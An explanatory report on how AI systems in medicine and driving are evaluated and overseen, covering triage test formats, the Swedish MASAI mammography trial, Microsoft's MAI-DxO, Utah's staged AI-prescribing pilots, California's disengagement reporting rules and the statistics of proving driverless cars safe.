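Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave one version of each of the 60 descriptions to six general-purpose models. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself. On the four emergency descriptions, the error rate depended on the format:

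| Patient's message | Model's answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Everyday language | Free text | 50% |
| Everyday language | One of four letters | 21% |

Many of the free-text answers that counted as errors were reasonable advice. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis, the models typically recommended checking blood sugar and ketones at once, seeing a doctor that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them. The graders, which were also language models, classified this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". In another experiment, GPT-5.2 did better in free text. It recommended emergency care for an asthma attack in all 25 free-text answers, but in only 4 of 25 when it had to choose a letter.

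The 17% can't be compared directly with ChatGPT Health's 52%, which comes from all 16 versions of each description. On the versions that Fraile Navarro and colleagues used, ChatGPT Health got one of the four emergencies wrong. Each format also produced new answers, so the experiment can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the graders scored it.

The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often such systems mishandle emergencies. The asthma problem persisted in every format, with the models usually rating the attack too low when the description gave symptoms but no measurements. There is some doubt about the right answer even here, because the doctor who reviewed the responses did not agree that the patient clearly needed the emergency department.

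Tests in all these formats ended after the model's first answer, although 37% of the free-text answers asked the patient a question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say the most important missing experiment is one in which the patient can reply with answers the researchers wrote in advance.

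## What do clinical trials and pilots add to accuracy comparisons?

In an accuracy comparison, such as the hip-fracture study, an AI system and doctors assess the same cases, and researchers count the correct answers. In a hospital, patients' outcomes also depend on who sees the system's answer, when they see it and what they do about it. A clinical trial tests all of this together, so its result reflects how the software is used as well as the software itself.

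In breast screening, AI's effect on radiologists' workload depends heavily on how it is used. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray), with further discussion of doubtful cases. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of ways to fit AI into this routine, includes a 2023 study by Marinovich in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists. This halved the initial readings, but the number of mammograms needing further discussion rose by 305% at one operating point and 113% at a stricter one. In another 2023 study, by Dahlblom, AI sorted the mammograms before radiologists read them. Initial readings fell by about as much, and further discussions fell by 28%.

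### The Swedish mammography trial

The MASAI trial compared AI-supported mammogram reading with standard reading by two radiologists. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of the two procedures. With random assignment, the groups differ at the start only by chance, so a later difference too large for chance to explain must come from the procedure.

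*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a procedure in which AI software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. If it was 8 or higher, they read the images unaided and then looked again with the AI's marks on suspicious areas. They had instructions to call back women in the riskiest 1% unless the alarm was obviously false. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience of breast imaging could read alone.

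The main results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) and *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The counts of cancers found between screenings come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
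|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but not statistically significantly so. If the two procedures had the same underlying rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The true effect could be anywhere from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

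The researchers designed the trial to rule out a large increase in interval cancers, not to prove a reduction. Because the AI procedure would save so much reading, they decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper limit of 18% is just within that margin. To have an 80% chance of confirming a real reduction of 12%, a trial would need about 570,000 women in each group, more than ten times as many as MASAI had.

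The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which is 338 out of 420 for the AI group. The other group was almost the same size but had only 355 known cancers, and chance may explain part of the gap of 65. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding those early can make treatment easier. Others might never have caused harm, in which case treating them was unnecessary. If the AI procedure had found 65 extra cancers of these kinds and prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 77.9%, more than half of the actual gain.

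The types of cancer detected give some reason for optimism. Hernström and colleagues report 53 more invasive cancers in the AI group, mainly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and 23 more in situ cancers, which have not yet spread into surrounding tissue. About half of those in situ cancers were high-grade, the kind more likely to become invasive.

The AI procedure needed 44% fewer readings, but each mammogram takes only 30 to 60 seconds to read, according to the Norwegian study *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. At that speed, the 48,000 readings saved in Sweden would have taken 400 to 800 hours, shared among 16 radiologists over 20 months. The Norwegian study found that halving the readings has only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, because they also examine women with symptoms.

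### What the radiologists delegated

At least one radiologist read each mammogram in the AI group. The AI's score determined only whether a second radiologist also read it, and the trial is good evidence for delegating that decision. The trial did not test letting the software clear low-risk mammograms without a human reader.

Letting the software clear mammograms without a radiologist would be a much bigger step. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the software version from the Swedish trial on Norwegian screening data. The software gave its top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, so about 13% scored 9 or lower. In the Swedish procedure, a radiologist could still catch those. If the software had cleared every mammogram scoring below 10, no radiologist would have seen them, although a lower cutoff would have missed fewer.

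Some evidence supports AI reading mammograms alone. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists (margin of error 93% to 104%) in ScreenTrustCAD, another prospective trial. But the AI and the radiologists read the same mammograms, so no woman's result depended on the AI alone.

The Swedish result also comes from one reading centre, one make of X-ray machine and mostly very experienced radiologists. The radiologists knew when they were the only reader, which may have made them more careful than they would be after years of routine use. A newer version of the software gives the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, which is probably an improvement, but it also changes which mammograms get a second reader. A clinic that adopts the newer version would be wise to check the scores on its own mammograms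 first, because the hip-fracture system's scores shifted so much between hospitals.

Many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening. They have a good case for doing so if they keep the trial's procedure, because a radiologist still sees every image and a clinic can easily go back to two readers.

### Microsoft's simulated cases

Trials like MASAI are most common for tasks that involve images. Among these tasks, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI assistance for doctors, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. Researchers still rely heavily on simulated cases to study open-ended diagnosis.

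The best-known recent example is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that appeared in *Science* in October 2026. It has one language model play five doctors. One ranks the three most likely diagnoses, one chooses tests and one argues against the favoured diagnosis, while the other two watch costs and check the work. 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a patient with weak legs, frequent falls, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 on its own pursued nerve disorders. MAI-DxO found that the patient had had stomach surgery and ate little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

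EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system scored 83% on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 80% on a separate set from an emergency department. General practitioners and general internists, who could look things up, got 36% of the hard cases right. On the more typical emergency cases, the system was 1.7 times as accurate as doctors, according to 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), so the doctors got about 47% right. The emergency result is more relevant to everyday care. Hospitals normally send hard cases to specialists, and the study didn't include any specialists.

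The doctors' score also depends on the test conditions. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that an earlier version of the system scored up to 85% on the journal's cases, more than four times the doctors' rate, so the doctors scored no more than about 21%. The system's score has hardly changed since then, but the doctors' score has risen to 36%.

In a simulated case, the system asks questions and orders tests, and the answers come from a finished record, for which doctors have already examined the patient, noticed signs such as loose teeth and asked about diet. A real patient may forget to mention a past surgery, misunderstand a question or refuse a test. The simulation also ends with a diagnosis, so it can't show whether the patient would have received the right treatment in time or suffered harm from unnecessary tests.

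A set of difficult cases also reveals little about false alarms. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* raised this concern about the earlier version, asking whether it was good at finding rare diseases but not at recognising common ones. Suppose a system identifies a rare disease in 83% of the patients who have it and wrongly suggests it in 2% of those who don't. If one patient in 1,000 has the disease, the system will raise about 24 false alarms for every correct diagnosis. A test that included only patients with rare diseases would measure the 83% but miss these false alarms.

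A lead of 33 percentage points on ordinary emergency cases is still a strong reason to run a trial. Microsoft plans a study at a US medical centre in which real patients will use the system.

### Delegation in stages in Utah

A pilot can start with very little delegation and add more as evidence accumulates, whereas a trial usually fixes the amount in advance. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions to adults who sign up. The system uses photographs of the face and answers to set questions. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and it must turn away or refer patients who are pregnant or have severe acne.

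ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which runs to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, a doctor reviews a sample each week. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives somewhat different rules for such pilots. Two doctors approve each prescription in the first stage, reviews are weekly in the second, and in the third they cover at least 10% of prescriptions each month. To move on from the first stage, a company must show at least 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors, and the system must have turned away every patient it should have.

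Whether the reviews find a problem depends mostly on how many prescriptions the doctors check. The table gives the chance that they see at least one error, assuming errors are independent and the doctors recognise every one.

| True error rate | 20 reviews | 100 reviews | 500 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 99% |
| 3% | 46% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 64% | 99% | Almost 100% |

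The first 100 patients would probably reveal an error rate of 3% or more, and the first 500 would probably reveal one above about 0.6%. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 could easily go undetected in both stages.

The samples in the third stage may be much less likely to reveal errors. Suppose the service issues 200 prescriptions a month and doctors check 10% of them, or 20. Doctors would need about 300 reviews for a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs 1% of the time. That would take 15 months, which is longer than the pilot lasts. If a software update tripled the error rate from 1% to 3%, the expected number of errors in the monthly sample would rise only from 0.2 to 0.6, too small a change to distinguish from chance. At 2,000 prescriptions a month, checking 10% would produce 300 reviews in about six weeks. While the service is small, a fixed number of reviews would therefore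 protect patients better than a fixed percentage.

The rule about patients the system must refuse has a similar weakness, because only those patients test it. If 2% of applicants are pregnant, 300 applications will include about six pregnant patients. A system that misses 39% of pregnant patients would still have a 5% chance of catching all six. The company could get a better answer sooner by submitting a few hundred invented applications from patients who should be refused, as an auditor would.

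### Agreement and correctness

Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. That figure doesn't show how serious the disagreements were, and a doctor who reviews only a photograph and a form will miss whatever they leave out. A doctor who sees the AI's choice first may also be inclined to accept it. On the other hand, two good doctors often choose different creams. If they agree with each other 96% of the time, we shouldn't expect much more from the AI.

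Utah has dealt with some of these problems in its older pilots, in which AI renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion's system to reach more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Another company, Doctronic, can renew nearly 200 medications. Its system could originally leave the first stage after 250 prescriptions in total, or little more than one per medication on average. The state now requires 250 for each group of medications, so good results in some groups are much less likely to obscure a weakness in another.

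Early results for Doctronic were reassuring but limited. In State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, officials reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that the system tended to be too cautious. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update after about three months, reports no serious safety incidents. But outside testers found possible weaknesses when users tried to mislead the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later stages.

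In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately, because they worried that the AI would renew prescriptions without enough clinical oversight. The state refused, and officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already operating safely because a doctor was still approving every renewal.

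That was a good reason not to stop the first stage, but it doesn't address the board's worry about the later stages, when a doctor's approval can no longer catch a mistake. For those stages, the state relies on the agreement figures and on its power to return to an earlier stage. Under its rules for acne pilots, a company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to approving every prescription.

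Acne creams are a sensible place to try this, since a poor choice usually does limited harm and the patient can stop using it. The case for waiting is much stronger for drugs where a single mistake can cause lasting injury, because reviewers would learn of the mistake only after it had harmed a patient. The acne pilot also won't show whether patients do better with the AI than with a doctor or no prescription, unless someone follows a comparable group who don't use it.

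## What did disengagement reports measure, and why did California replace them?

California lets companies delegate driving in stages, much as Utah does with prescriptions. A company first tests its cars with a safety driver at the wheel, then without one, and needs another permit to run a commercial service. For about a decade, the best-known public data from the testing stages were counts of disengagements, times when a car switches from automated to human driving because of a fault or for safety.

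### What counted, and what didn't

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as switching off the automated system when the technology had failed, or when safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. In a driverless test, switching off the system counted when the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it.

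Every company with a testing permit had to file an annual report. For each disengagement, the company gave the type of road, the cause, and whether the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated it. It also reported how many miles each car drove in automated mode each month.

The disengagement reports excluded everything a company did under a commercial permit, as well as driving in simulation, on private roads, in other states and with simpler systems that a driver must supervise constantly, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' announcement *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Waymo, the main robotaxi operator, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April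 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). All companies' test miles came to less than 25 million over roughly the same period, so the reports left out most of Waymo's driving.

### The last figures

From December 2024 to November 2025, companies drove more than 9 million test miles in California, 4.192 million of them with no driver. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release from an advocacy group, gives these figures from the state's data:

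| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |
| Nuro, a year earlier | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |

The three companies' miles add up to 4.7 million, close to the state's total for tests with a safety driver, so the table probably leaves out driverless tests.

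Consumer Watchdog used the figures to argue that Nuro was not ready to supply robotaxis to Uber, but the DMV says the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". If disengagements are independent, Zoox's 20 are compatible with an underlying average of about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement. Even the low end is at least twice Waymo's figure, so chance is not the main problem with such comparisons, but the gap doesn't show that Zoox's system is safer than Waymo's.

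### Why a safer fleet can report more disengagements

The Robot Report points out that companies decided for themselves what counted as a disengagement. The legal definition required them to judge whether safety had made a takeover necessary. The California DMV did not describe the rule consistently either. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. A company that followed this description would have reported many more disengagements than one that followed the legal definition.

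Test drivers also differ in how long they wait before taking over. Suppose two companies each drive a million test miles on the same roads, and every dangerous mistake by the system causes a crash unless the driver takes over. Company A tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure. Company B tells its drivers to wait until a crash seems imminent, and sometimes they wait too long.

| | Company A | Company B |
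|---|---|---|
| Dangerous mistakes by the system | 20 | 100 |
| Takeovers that prevent a crash | 19 | 80 |
| Precautionary takeovers | 181 | 0 |
| Reported disengagements | 200 | 80 |
| Miles per disengagement | 5,000 | 12,500 |
| Crashes during testing | 1 | 20 |

Company B's figure is two and a half times as good as Company A's, although its system makes five times as many dangerous mistakes. If both companies removed their drivers, A could expect 20 crashes per million miles and B 100. Its drivers' slow reactions improve Company B's figure, because a mistake that nobody catches in time doesn't count as a disengagement. If they had prevented all 100 crashes, the figure would have fallen to 10,000 miles. Crash reports would show the difference between the companies, but only after people had been put at risk.

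A company can also improve its figure by choosing easier roads. Suppose its cars need one takeover per 1,000 miles downtown and one per 20,000 miles in the suburbs. If it drives half its miles in each, it averages about 1,900 miles per disengagement. If it cuts the downtown share to a tenth, the average rises to about 6,900 with no change to the software. A company that moves its tests to harder streets will look worse even as its system improves. Nuro's figure fell by two thirds in 2025, but the totals alone can't show whether its system got worse, its routes got harder or its drivers became more careful.

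### The incentive to report a good number

Claims Journal (2020) called the reports a selective snapshot, but also the only standardised measure of the technology available to the US public. Journalists used the reports to rank companies every year, so companies had a reason to care about their numbers even if they thought the numbers meant little. According to The Robot Report, Cruise and Waymo were among the many companies that called the reports misleading. Yet Cruise announced in a blog post that it had averaged 28,520 miles per "reportable" disengagement in 2020, and Waymo published a post when its figure doubled in 2018.

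Apple's miles per disengagement rose from about one to 118 in a single year, while the company sharply cut its test mileage. Better software may explain some of the increase, but a change in where Apple drove or what it counted could have had the same effect. The rule left companies so much discretion that they could produce such jumps without lying.

The incentive could also make the tests less safe. If managers judge a test team by its miles per disengagement, drivers have a reason to wait a little longer before taking over. A good measure of safety would not count an early takeover against the company.

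### What happens when the driver leaves

A safety driver prevents most of the harm that a system's mistakes would otherwise cause. Once the driver leaves, the public depends on the system and any help it gets from remote staff. Disengagement counts became least informative at that point. The legal definition covered driverless tests, but no one was at the wheel to notice a mistake and take over, and reporting stopped once cars entered commercial service.

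The Assembly committee describes two accidents that show what the counts could leave out. In October 2021, small rounding errors caused the automated system in a Pony.ai test car to shut down, and within 2.5 seconds the car had crashed into a traffic sign. If an alert driver had been at the wheel, the same shutdown might have appeared only as another disengagement in an annual report. The DMV later let the company resume testing, but only with a safety driver.

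The second accident involved Cruise, whose disengagement figures had been among the best. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked them into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. A person at the wheel would almost certainly have kept the car still, and the event would have added at most one disengagement to Cruise's total. Cruise lost its permit after officials accused it of misrepresenting the crash, and never resumed driverless service.

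### What the reports were good for

Disengagement reports were more useful for tracking one company over time, as long as its routes and reporting practices stayed roughly the same. The Robot Report lists Zoox at 283 miles per disengagement in 2017 and 1,923 in 2018. By 2025 the figure was more than 200 times its 2017 level. Easier routes and stricter definitions could account for part of that, but such a large improvement probably reflects real progress. Small year-to-year changes are much harder to interpret.

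The descriptions of individual disengagements also included details that were lost in the averages. A company that learns its drivers often take over near roadworks has a better idea of what to fix than one that knows only its overall rate. From the 2020 reports onward, the DMV published who or what had initiated each disengagement. This matters because a system that detects its own fault and hands over control is less worrying than one that misses the fault and continues until the driver intervenes.

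The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) used disengagement reports to study the current limitations of automated driving. *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* (Skokan and Mareček, 2025) examined whether the reports could be used to track the technology's development.

### The rules of April 2026

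Lawmakers and regulators first considered collecting more disengagement data. The California Legislature's 2024 bill *CA AB3061* would have extended the reports to commercial service. The DMV's early drafts also expanded them. Carmakers objected, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024) called the wider data requirements "overly broad, burdensome". In December 2025 the DMV dropped disengagement reports from its proposal, accepting the industry's argument that many takeovers are routine and have little to do with safety.

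The final rules took the same approach. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced their approval on 28 April. In the final text, California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the section that used to define disengagements now deals with companies' right to a hearing, and new sections set out the replacement measures:

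| Measure | What companies report | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Tests with a driver; a similar duty covers commercial service |
| Immobilised vehicles | A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and can't continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on site or remotely | Driverless tests and commercial service |
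| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second | Tests on roads with limits of 35 mph or more |
| Police notices | An officer sees an apparent traffic violation by a car in automated mode | Tests and commercial service, from 1 July 2026 |

Companies must also report their mileage and crashes. The reports on system failures, immobilised vehicles, braking and mileage became compulsory 120 days after the rules took effect. Test results are now due monthly instead of yearly. The DMV can now also act on what it learns by limiting a company's fleet size, hours or area, whereas before it could only suspend or revoke a permit.

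### Do the new measures avoid the old faults?

The rules almost completely fix one problem. A test driver who takes over as a precaution no longer adds to the count unless the system has malfunctioned, so companies have less reason to discourage caution. Companies also can't leave out a malfunction just because a simulation suggests it would have caused no harm.

But companies still decide what to report as a system failure. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), called the term "entirely subjective" in its comments on the December draft. The new definition may also miss an important kind of mistake. For example, a car might misjudge a cyclist's path while every component works normally, so that the driver has to swerve. The old definition counted that takeover because safety required it, but under the new one a company could argue that nothing had malfunctioned. KataGo also had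 no malfunction when it misjudged the rings of stones. A stricter reading, on which any such misjudgment shows that the system can't drive reliably, would include these cases, but the text doesn't clearly require it.

Companies also have a reason to prefer the narrow reading, because anyone applying for a commercial permit must submit the previous year's system failures.

Companies are also still hard to compare because they choose different roads. They must give the coordinates of each failure but only the total miles for each car. For example, the DMV might see that ten failures happened downtown, but not whether the cars drove 1,000 or 100,000 miles there. SFMTA had asked for mileage by county and large city, which would have made a fair comparison much easier.

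Immobilisation reports cover driverless service, where the old system was weakest. They also record whether several of a company's cars got stuck close together, which can be a sign of correlated failure. In a correlated failure, many copies of one system fail together because they share a weakness. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

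Even so, many of those stops might not count under the new definition. If a remote assistant advises a stuck car and the car then continues by itself, nobody has retrieved or driven it. SFMTA warned that a car could block a street for 10, 20 or 30 minutes while waiting for such advice, and its operator would not have to report the stop. A simple time limit, such as requiring a report for any stop of more than two minutes in a traffic lane, would be harder to avoid.

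The braking rule has the clearest definition, because software can apply it automatically to a car's speed records. The DMV left out slower roads because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision at higher speeds. But almost no San Francisco streets apart from freeways have limits of 35 mph or more, so the rule will miss most sudden stops for pedestrians in the city where California's automated cars have driven most. Hard braking is also ambiguous, because it may mean that a car reacted well to a child running into the road or that it failed to slow down earlier. A company that made its cars brake more gently would report fewer events but might hit more people.

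Of the four measures, only police notices start with someone outside the company. This makes them harder to manipulate, but they depend on an officer seeing the violation and having time to write it up. SFMTA expected the form's long written section to discourage officers from using it. The Assembly committee notes that the rules set no penalty for a notice and that it is unclear what the DMV will do with one.

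The DMV can check some of what companies report by asking for sensor data and video from the 30 seconds before a failure. But to find out whether companies count honestly, it would also need to look at takeovers they chose not to report. The rules give it broad powers to ask about particular incidents, but they don't require companies to submit a regular sample of those takeovers.

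## How many miles does it take to show that driverless cars are safer than people?

Crashes are a more direct measure of safety than disengagements, because a crash count doesn't depend on when a test driver decides to take over. But fatal crashes are rare. In 2013, there were about 1.09 deaths on US roads for every 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet can go a very long way without a death and still be more dangerous than human drivers.

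### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, so that one result tells us nothing about the next. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

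p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, after n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The true rate may be far lower.

For road deaths, each mile counts as a trial. Showing that a fleet's death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles takes 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's driverless car project, later Waymo, had 55 cars at the time, which had driven about 1.3 million miles. The report concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving them before release.

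### Why a modest improvement takes billions of miles

The 275 million miles are a minimum, because a fleet can be safer than people and still have a death within that distance. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A fleet with 20% fewer deaths has only a 9% chance, so it would usually fail this test too. To tell the two fleets apart, we have to let both drive far enough to have many deaths and then compare the totals.

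Over 5 billion miles, we would expect about 54 deaths with human drivers and 43 with the safer fleet. Luck typically moves a count of 43 up or down by about its square root, or 6.6. The gap of 11 is about 1.645 times as large as that, which is just enough for 95% confidence. If h is the human death rate and r is the fleet's, the general formula is

n = r × ((1.645 + z) / (h − r))².

The value of z depends on the chance we want of detecting a real improvement. It is 0 for a 50% chance and 0.84 for an 80% chance. For a 20% improvement, Kalra and Paddock get 5 billion miles for a 50% chance and 11 billion for 80%. Because the formula squares the gap, smaller improvements take far more miles to detect. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles for an 80% chance.

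*Automated Driving System Safety* objects that such estimates use a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) is right about that, but it makes little difference for a 20% improvement, where we expect dozens of deaths. It matters for a large improvement, where there may be only one or two. An exact calculation gives these distances:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
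|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

A fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would have an 87% chance of two deaths or fewer in 578 million miles. So a few hundred million miles can be enough if the cars are much safer than people.

### What a software update does to the evidence

These calculations assume that trials are independent and that the software and roads don't change. They also assume a fixed human death rate, although it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, mostly because cars improved.

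Strictly speaking, a software update creates a new system with no record of its own. Waymo (2026) counted more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026, and the company's safety page gives 271.3 million by the end of June, an increase of about 17 million miles a month. If Waymo released new software every month and counted only the miles since the release, a month without a death would show only that the death rate was below about 18 per 100 million miles, or 16 times the national average.

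Less serious crashes provide evidence much faster. At its average rate so far, the fleet would have about 11 injury crashes in 17 million miles, compared with 64 for human drivers. If an update doubled the number of injury crashes, the increase would probably be noticeable within a month or two.

Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions. It argues that splitting them would leave too little data for each version, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that safety researchers also group different manufacturers' emergency braking systems. Each version must also pass the company's own tests before release. Combining the miles is reasonable if updates rarely make the cars worse, but if an update did, the combined average could take a long time to show it.

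Updates can also take the cars onto new roads. Waymo's comparisons cover only surface streets, because its cars haven't driven enough on freeways. None of the cities in the comparisons gets much snow, so a good record in Phoenix is weak evidence of how safe the cars would be in a Chicago winter.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area with human driving in the same places. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

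| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

The top row represents about three crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the benchmark is exactly right.

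The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. Among crashes with injuries, Waymo had 15 collisions with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. But it had 88 front-to-rear collisions, only 48% fewer than expected, though a careful driver can do little about being hit from behind.

Waymo's researchers built the benchmark from police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where its cars operate. They kept only passenger vehicles, excluded freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since dense districts have more crashes. They also increased the human injury rate, because US regulators estimate that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Without that increase, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

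The researchers made no such increase for serious injuries or airbags, which probably makes Waymo's lead in those rows look smaller than it is. But the serious-injury count depends on police reports that Waymo has to request, so it may miss crashes whose reports haven't arrived.

### An independent comparison

Waymo has an interest in the result, so a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, is a useful check. The study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), used data on crashes from July 2021 to December 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles.

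Companies had to report even tiny scrapes to the federal government, but people often don't report crashes at all. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Of 736 crashes across all companies, they counted only 22%, including doubtful cases. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%. Crashes with injuries were 81% less common.

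Estimates of Waymo's safety advantage in San Francisco depend on the benchmark. In their IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate there at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Some of the gap exists because Waymo's benchmark is increased to account for unreported crashes. Much of the rest is probably due to geography, because the IIHS rate covers the whole urban area and Waymo's gives most weight to the busiest districts. Waymo had fewer injury crashes than people in both comparisons, 76% fewer in the IIHS study and 90% fewer in its own. But for all crashes that people would report, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo did slightly worse than people, though there was very little data.

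Only Waymo publishes enough mileage for such comparisons. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that report to the federal government. Its findings on intersection and single-vehicle crashes agree with Waymo's, but it can't show how often any company's cars crash. IIHS president David Harkey says in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present data system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

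### Insurance claims

Insurance claims don't depend on what people tell the police. They also partly reflect fault, since a liability claim seeks money from the party that may have caused the harm. The reinsurance company Swiss Re and Waymo compared claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with people driving newer cars with modern safety aids.

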